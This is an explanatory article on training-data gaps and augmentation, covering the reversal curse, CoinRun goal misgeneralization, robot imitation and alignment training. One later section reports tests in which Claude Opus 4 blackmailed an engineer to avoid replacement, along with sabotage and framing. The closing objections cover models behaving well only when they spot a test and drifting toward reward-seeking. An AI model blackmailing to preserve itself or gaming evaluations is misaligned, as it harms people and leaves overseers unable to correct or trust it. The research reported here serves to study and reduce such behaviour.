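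The gains were much smaller when Golovneva and colleagues used reversal in pretraining. They trained one model on 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary text and another on half as much text, both forward and reversed. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, the first model named the celebrity 3.9% of the time and the second 10.4%. The second model, with half as much distinct text to learn from, also averaged about 2 points lower on standard tests.

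### Adding a model's own inferences

A language model can also write the missing direction in normal prose. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made use of the fact that models reverse statements well when they can see them in the prompt. Their method works as follows:

1. Give a language model each training sentence and ask for rephrasings and reversals that follow from it.
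2. Give it the whole training set together with one document, and ask what follows from that document in combination with the rest.
3. Add the answers to the training set and fine-tune on everything.

The researchers' prompt includes the example "trillips are taller than zax". A paraphrase such as "trillips have greater height than zax" still puts trillips first. The model also writes "zax are shorter than trillips", which changes the order and the relation. The second step can add conclusions that no single sentence contains. If one document states that all glon are yomp and another that all troff are glon, the model can write that all troff are yomp.

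Lampinen and colleagues tested the method on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. The fine-tuned model had to pick the right name from four. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names it had seen after a description in training. With the added inferences, accuracy was close to 100%.

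The added text contains no new facts about the celebrities, so the information argument about image generators still applies. Here, though, the original facts were sufficient, and ordinary fine-tuning had failed to make them usable. The model that wrote the inferences used general knowledge that "taller" reversed is "shorter" to write out the conclusion before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model could learn it directly.

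Augmentation also worked better when the researchers made each sentence a separate training example. If a paraphrase and its original are in the same document, whichever comes first makes the second easy to predict, so the model may learn less from it.

The method worked less well when the training set contained very little about the subject of a question. In one test, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names. For some categories, the training text gave only the parent category, as if it said that an eagle is a bird and nothing else about eagles. Questions about these categories remained hard even with augmentation, although the answers followed from the text.

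In the same hierarchy, ordinary fine-tuning did better than guessing on reversed facts. The researchers suggest that related statements helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may more easily infer that an eagle is a bird if it was also trained on "eagles have wings". A fact that appears with related statements may therefore need less augmentation than an isolated one.

Whoever writes the inferences must also know which reversals are valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that exchanging A and B can produce a statement that does not follow. For example, "Every cow is an animal" does not imply that every animal is a cow. A program that reverses statements without checking them could fill a training set with such errors.

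### Reversal without reversed facts

All these remedies make the model predict the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that does not. It adds sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". The added sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but with them a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters correctly answered up to 50% of reversed questions, compared with almost none after training on the facts alone.

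Ma and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for a very small language model. Many settings of its weights fit the training data, and gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, tends towards one with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is a measure of a matrix's size that favours simple, repetitive patterns. A simplified version has one couple and four weights, with t as the untrained link from Bob back to Alice:

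| | Answer "Alice" | Answer "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 1 if the identity sentences are present, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Question about Bob | t | 1 if the identity sentences are present, otherwise 0 |

Without the identity sentences, the nuclear norm is 1 + |t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the model learns no reverse link from Bob to Alice. With them, the norm is √(5 − 2t + t²) for t between 0 and 1, which falls from 2.24 at t = 0 to 2 at t = 1, so the solution with the smallest norm now includes the reverse link.

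This is an exception to the argument from two indistinguishable rules. A model with the reverse link and one without it both fit the augmented data perfectly, but the added sentences change which one training produces. The proof assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as opposites, which it would have to learn from other text. Even at its best, the method left half of the reversed questions unanswered.

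### The reversal effect in newer models

The training objective also affects whether a model can reverse a fact. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, correctly answered about 80% of reversed questions, while Llama answered none correctly.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined why filling in blanks helps. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, Google's 4-billion-parameter model from 2025. With ordinary next-word training, its accuracy on reversed facts was still close to 0%. They then put a copy of each sentence, with some words blanked out, before the complete sentence, so that the model had to work out the missing words. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy fell back to 0% if the blanks never covered the first name in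 a fact.

The model also seemed to store the two directions separately. Its internal state for a fact was far from its state for the reverse. A simple classifier could not distinguish a fact paired with its reverse from a pair of unrelated facts, though it might have missed a more complex connection. By filling in blanks, the model had apparently learned many facts in both directions but not a general way to reverse a fact.

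This is consistent with the result for identity sentences, because "The name of Alice is Alice" also trains the model to predict Alice's name, although not from Bob's.

These recent experiments show that the reversal effect persisted after GPT-3, but they used small or older models, so they do not show how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail this way. A very large training set probably contains most well-known facts in both orders, which would hide the problem. Facts stated only once or twice are more likely to appear in only one order. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important text before pretraining, because fine-tuning is often too late.

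## Agents and AI assistants trained on too narrow a set of situations

An agent is a system that chooses a series of actions, such as the moves in a video game or the steps in booking a flight. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the actions that lead to a reward. If the training situations have gaps, the agent can be incompetent in new situations, or it can remain skilful but pursue the wrong goal.

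### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on as many as it needs.

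In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

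An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The training levels were consistent with more than two possible goals. Langosco and colleagues' agent had an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin did not clearly change them. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Apparently, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

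### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels (about 2,000 in 100,000) had a randomly placed coin, the agents ran past it much less often, and a larger share helped more.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to get coins anywhere in a level. This is good evidence that an agent can generalise well beyond the coin positions in its training set, once those positions vary enough to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

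A little variation was not enough in another game, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese within larger and larger regions around the corner during training. Performance improved, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

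Training can also differ from testing in the proportions of familiar objects. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

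### Why new colours could not settle the goal

The 100,000 original levels already had many different layouts and obstacles. Changing their colours or textures would have added more variety, but it would not have separated the two goals:

| Training level | Reward for going to the coin | Reward for running to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | 10 | 10 |
| Coin at the end, with new colours and textures | 10 | 10 |
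| Coin away from the route to the end | 10 | 0 |

The argument about two indistinguishable rules also applies here, with rewards in place of labels. Moving the coin is a targeted augmentation, and the game gives the correct reward for each altered level.

Adding new colours to the training data can help when colour is the misleading feature. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. If the goal was the line, varying its colour in training would have shown that colour did not matter, but the researchers did not try this.

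Unlabelled examples can also supply the missing information. *CoinRun* describes an agent, trained with a method called ACE, that learned to pursue the coin after further training without rewards in levels where the coin had been moved. As with the galaxy images from a new telescope, the method required access to the new situations but not to the right answers.

### Exploring more of each training situation

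An agent can sometimes create its own useful training examples by visiting places it doesn't need to visit. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small cross-shaped world. The agent starts at one of the four ends and has to reach the centre. In training, each starting point has its own background colour, so the agent can choose its direction from the colour alone.

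An agent that practises only the shortest routes can therefore learn to follow the colours. In the experiment, such an agent solved all four training situations but failed on a white background. A second agent first wandered to other ends of the cross and then headed for the centre. It saw every colour at every end, so colour no longer predicted the right move. It learned to ignore colour and did much better on the white background, even though it had seen no new colours in training.

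Weltevrede and colleagues call a situation reachable if the agent could encounter it in training. The white background was unreachable because the agent could not change the colour with any sequence of moves. More practice in reachable situations helped by breaking a misleading link, much as pasting an image of a cow onto a sand background does.

More exploration is not always better, however, because the extra examples need correct training targets. Some agents learn to estimate the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. For each step, they calculate a target from their own estimates:

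target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action the agent would choose there, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If the agent has rarely tried a′ in s′, the target is little better than a guess, and training on it is like training on a wrong label.

To get more accurate targets, Weltevrede and colleagues developed a method called Explore-Go:

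1. At the start of each attempt, the agent explores for a random number of steps and ignores the reward.
2. It treats wherever it ends up as a new starting point and tries to complete the task from there.
3. The main agent trains only on the second part.

Researchers tested Explore-Go in a world of four rooms connected by doorways, with 200 training situations and 200 unreachable ones, meaning that their combinations of doorways and goal location did not occur in training. Explore-Go improved performance in the unreachable situations with two learning algorithms. Another method, which explored throughout training, visited more of the world but had less accurate estimates and did worse in the unreachable situations.

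These results suggest that augmentation can help even in situations that the altered examples don't directly resemble. But most of the tasks involved reaching a place, and the same random process generated the training and test situations. Exploration also could not have solved the coin problem, because the coin is always at the end of a training level, however much of the level the agent explores.

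### Generated examples for robots

Robots often learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of by trial and error. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) found that training for a long time on a fixed set of demonstrations can make a robot better on average but worse in difficult situations.

They use "coverage" for the share of starting situations in which a robot succeeds at least once in k attempts. This describes the robot's behaviour and not its training set. If q(c) is the chance of success in one attempt from starting situation c, the measure is

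pass@k = average over c of [1 − (1 − q(c))^k]

Suppose there are two starting situations, one easy and one hard:

| | Success in the easy one | Success in the hard one | Average, one attempt | Average, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60% | 20% | 40% | 95% |
| Late in training | 95% | 1% | 48% | 55% |

The robot now succeeds more often on average, but it has almost lost the ability to handle the hard situation. The researchers found a milder form of this pattern in simulated tasks such as threading and cleaning up a mug, with 200 demonstrations per task.

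The likely cause was overfitting. The team trained two models on separate sets of 200 demonstrations and compared their actions in the same new situations. The models' choices became more alike at first, then less alike as each model fitted the details of its own set.

The team's augmentation method, JointAug, trains a generator on the demonstrations and uses it to produce new pairs of an observation and a matching action. The generator produces these pairs around the point in its training when it starts to copy the demonstrations too closely. The robot then trains on equal amounts of real and generated data. On the simulated tasks, this prevented the late drop in ten-attempt success and maintained or raised one-attempt success.

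Generating the actions and observations together seems to matter. An earlier method, PostBC, altered only the actions. It also reduced the late loss, but it lowered one-attempt success on some tasks, probably because some of the altered actions no longer suited what the robot saw.

JointAug's generator learned only from the original demonstrations, so it had no other information about situations missing from them. The test situations were new but of the same kind as those in training. The experiment is strong evidence that augmentation can help a model use its examples better, but it doesn't test whether augmentation helps with kinds of situations missing from training. A real robot trained on 680 demonstrations of pushing a block showed a similar late decline, but the team did not test JointAug on it.

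### Language models that always act

Many AI assistants are now also agents that can read email, run programs and change files, usually through software tools that the developer describes to the model. Their training can omit entire kinds of decisions.

*LegoEnv* (2026) trained language models in simulated workplaces where every request required at least one change. Two of the weaker models then scored five to eight points lower at recognising irrelevant requests. The training had penalised certain wrong changes but never rewarded a model for declining a request, and more workplaces of the same kind would not have filled this gap.

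Combining training tasks can help a model generalise. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) joined separate reasoning tasks into longer ones. A model trained on the combined tasks earned rewards more slowly than one trained on the separate tasks, but it kept improving on other tests, so fast progress in training was a poor guide to how well the model would generalise.

### Claude and the missing training situations

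In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found a more serious gap. In fictional tests, models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. One test gave the model control of an email account and revealed both that it was going to be replaced and compromising information about the engineer in charge. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases.

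Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends, consisted of ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that this lack of tool use in training was largely responsible for the model's misaligned behavior. They suggest that, in situations its alignment training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI.

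Two findings support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the fictional scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour may have been partly tied to the Claude character. Further conversation-based training of a smaller model lowered the rate of harmful actions only slightly, and the improvement soon stopped.

### Close examples, reasons and advice

The researchers first tried to fill the gap directly by having Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas like those in the tests, in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not use those means and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

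They also made versions in which the AI discussed its values and the reasons for its choice. Finally, they wrote conversations in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. These differ much more from the tests, because the AI does not face the dilemma itself and takes no action. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

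| Additional training data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good choices and reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the second row, the model improved only modestly, even though thousands of training examples showed the right choice in situations very like the tests. This is evidence that covering similar situations is not always enough. One possible reason is that the model wrote the responses itself, so training on them mostly reinforced what it already did. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise that many of the responses ignored the unethical option without explaining why it was wrong.

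The results for the advice data show that the quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as well as the range of situations. Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should think and behave. On the same dilemmas, the rate of harmful actions was about 1% with this step and 19% without it.

Training on the advice data also generalised more widely. It gave the best overall score on an automated assessment of many kinds of bad behaviour outside the three tests, while training on the similar dilemmas did not improve the score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore pass a test because its training data covered that test, yet remain unreliable elsewhere.

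### Stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's default behavior by training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. Training on a large and varied set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the table because this experiment used a different starting model and only the blackmail test.

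Another experiment comes closer to ordinary data augmentation. The researchers took harmful requests from conversation-based reinforcement learning and, without changing the users' messages, added descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request, along with more varied background instructions. With these additions, results on the dilemma tests improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount.

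This change resembles a targeted augmentation. The presence of tools was one difference between the tests and the training conversations, and it should not affect whether a model behaves ethically. Because the researchers changed the instructions at the same time, the result doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, improved behaviour on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, but found much weaker effects on two other models. They suspect that their generated data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

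Anthropic reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 up to the time of the study resorted to blackmail in its tests, though a footnote may exclude some models. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the tests cover a limited set of scenarios and can't rule out harmful actions in other situations.

### Proposals for broader alignment training

Developers could also look for gaps in the training data before a model fails. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes adding new kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user who wants the AI to escape its developer's control, or whether to steer people towards an outcome they would probably like. It also proposes varying the context of each decision, including its details and length.

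The proposal illustrates the difference with an image classifier trained on forks with three to five prongs. A new photograph of a four-pronged fork is an easy test, even from a slightly different angle. A two-pronged fork is harder because it has fewer prongs than any fork in the training set. Training on more lighting conditions and table patterns would make the classifier more reliable in general, but it would need forks with other numbers of prongs to learn where the category ends.

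Developers of self-driving cars have a more systematic way to find gaps, called coverage-driven verification. Adapted to AI assistants, it would work roughly as follows:

1. List the features of a situation that might matter, such as the AI's role, the kind of temptation and the severity of the possible harm.
2. Generate scenarios that cover each pair of values, and choose the other features at random.
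3. Record how often each pair has occurred and how often the model failed.
4. Add training data where failures are common and more tests where scenarios are scarce.
5. Revise the list of features when a failure doesn't fit it.

Testing pairs keeps the task manageable. Six features with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 complete combinations but only 375 pairs of values, and each scenario covers 15 of those pairs. The method would miss a failure that requires three particular values together, unless the random choices happened to include that combination.

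For AI assistants, this is still an argument by analogy, not an experimental result. The analogy is weaker if a model looks for the situations in which its tests are weakest, because failure rates are then much less useful than when mistakes are accidental.

### Objections to broader training

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that no list of situations can be complete. Supporters of coverage-driven testing reply that it is meant to direct effort to the largest known risks. But a map of situations shows gaps only in the features someone has listed. A map of CoinRun levels with entries for enemies, obstacles and colours would have looked full even though the coin was in the same place in every level.

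Choosing the features is harder for language than for a video game. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that nobody knows how to describe the full range of a language model's inputs, or which differences between them matter. The author agrees, and gives the example that training meant to teach honesty might teach a model to be honest only when someone can check.

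Another reader argues that Anthropic had already tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that this made the model more likely to recognise tests. Unusual dilemmas can look artificial, so a model might learn to behave well only when a situation looks like a test. Its scores would then improve more than its ordinary behaviour. The author calls this bad news and suggests that more varied and realistic contexts might help, but is unsure how much.

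Added training could also backfire if it conflicts with a model's other training. In one hypothetical case, a system has learned to seek power and reason well, and then receives a little extra training to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. A capable system might notice the conflict and reject the conclusion, and the added examples would then give its developers false confidence.

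Another objection is that more varied reinforcement learning tasks could favor reward-seeking, the general strategy of working out what will be rewarded. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to compare this strategy with habits that earn rewards in particular tasks. If a developer spreads 1,000 successful attempts over 10 tasks, training can strengthen a separate habit for each task 100 times. With 1,000 tasks, each habit is strengthened only once, while the general strategy could be strengthened by all 1,000 successes. In the model, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

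Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements could help test the prediction that a reward-seeking model could behave well in every training situation but differently where it expects no reward for good behaviour. The simplified model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more variety in training is not always safer, but it does not show that broader alignment training has led to such behaviour in practice.

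Anthropic's advice conversations and stories avoid this pressure because the model learns from them by imitation, not from rewards. Models that behaved better after this training also kept their lead through later reinforcement learning, but that later training rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in situations that encourage it.
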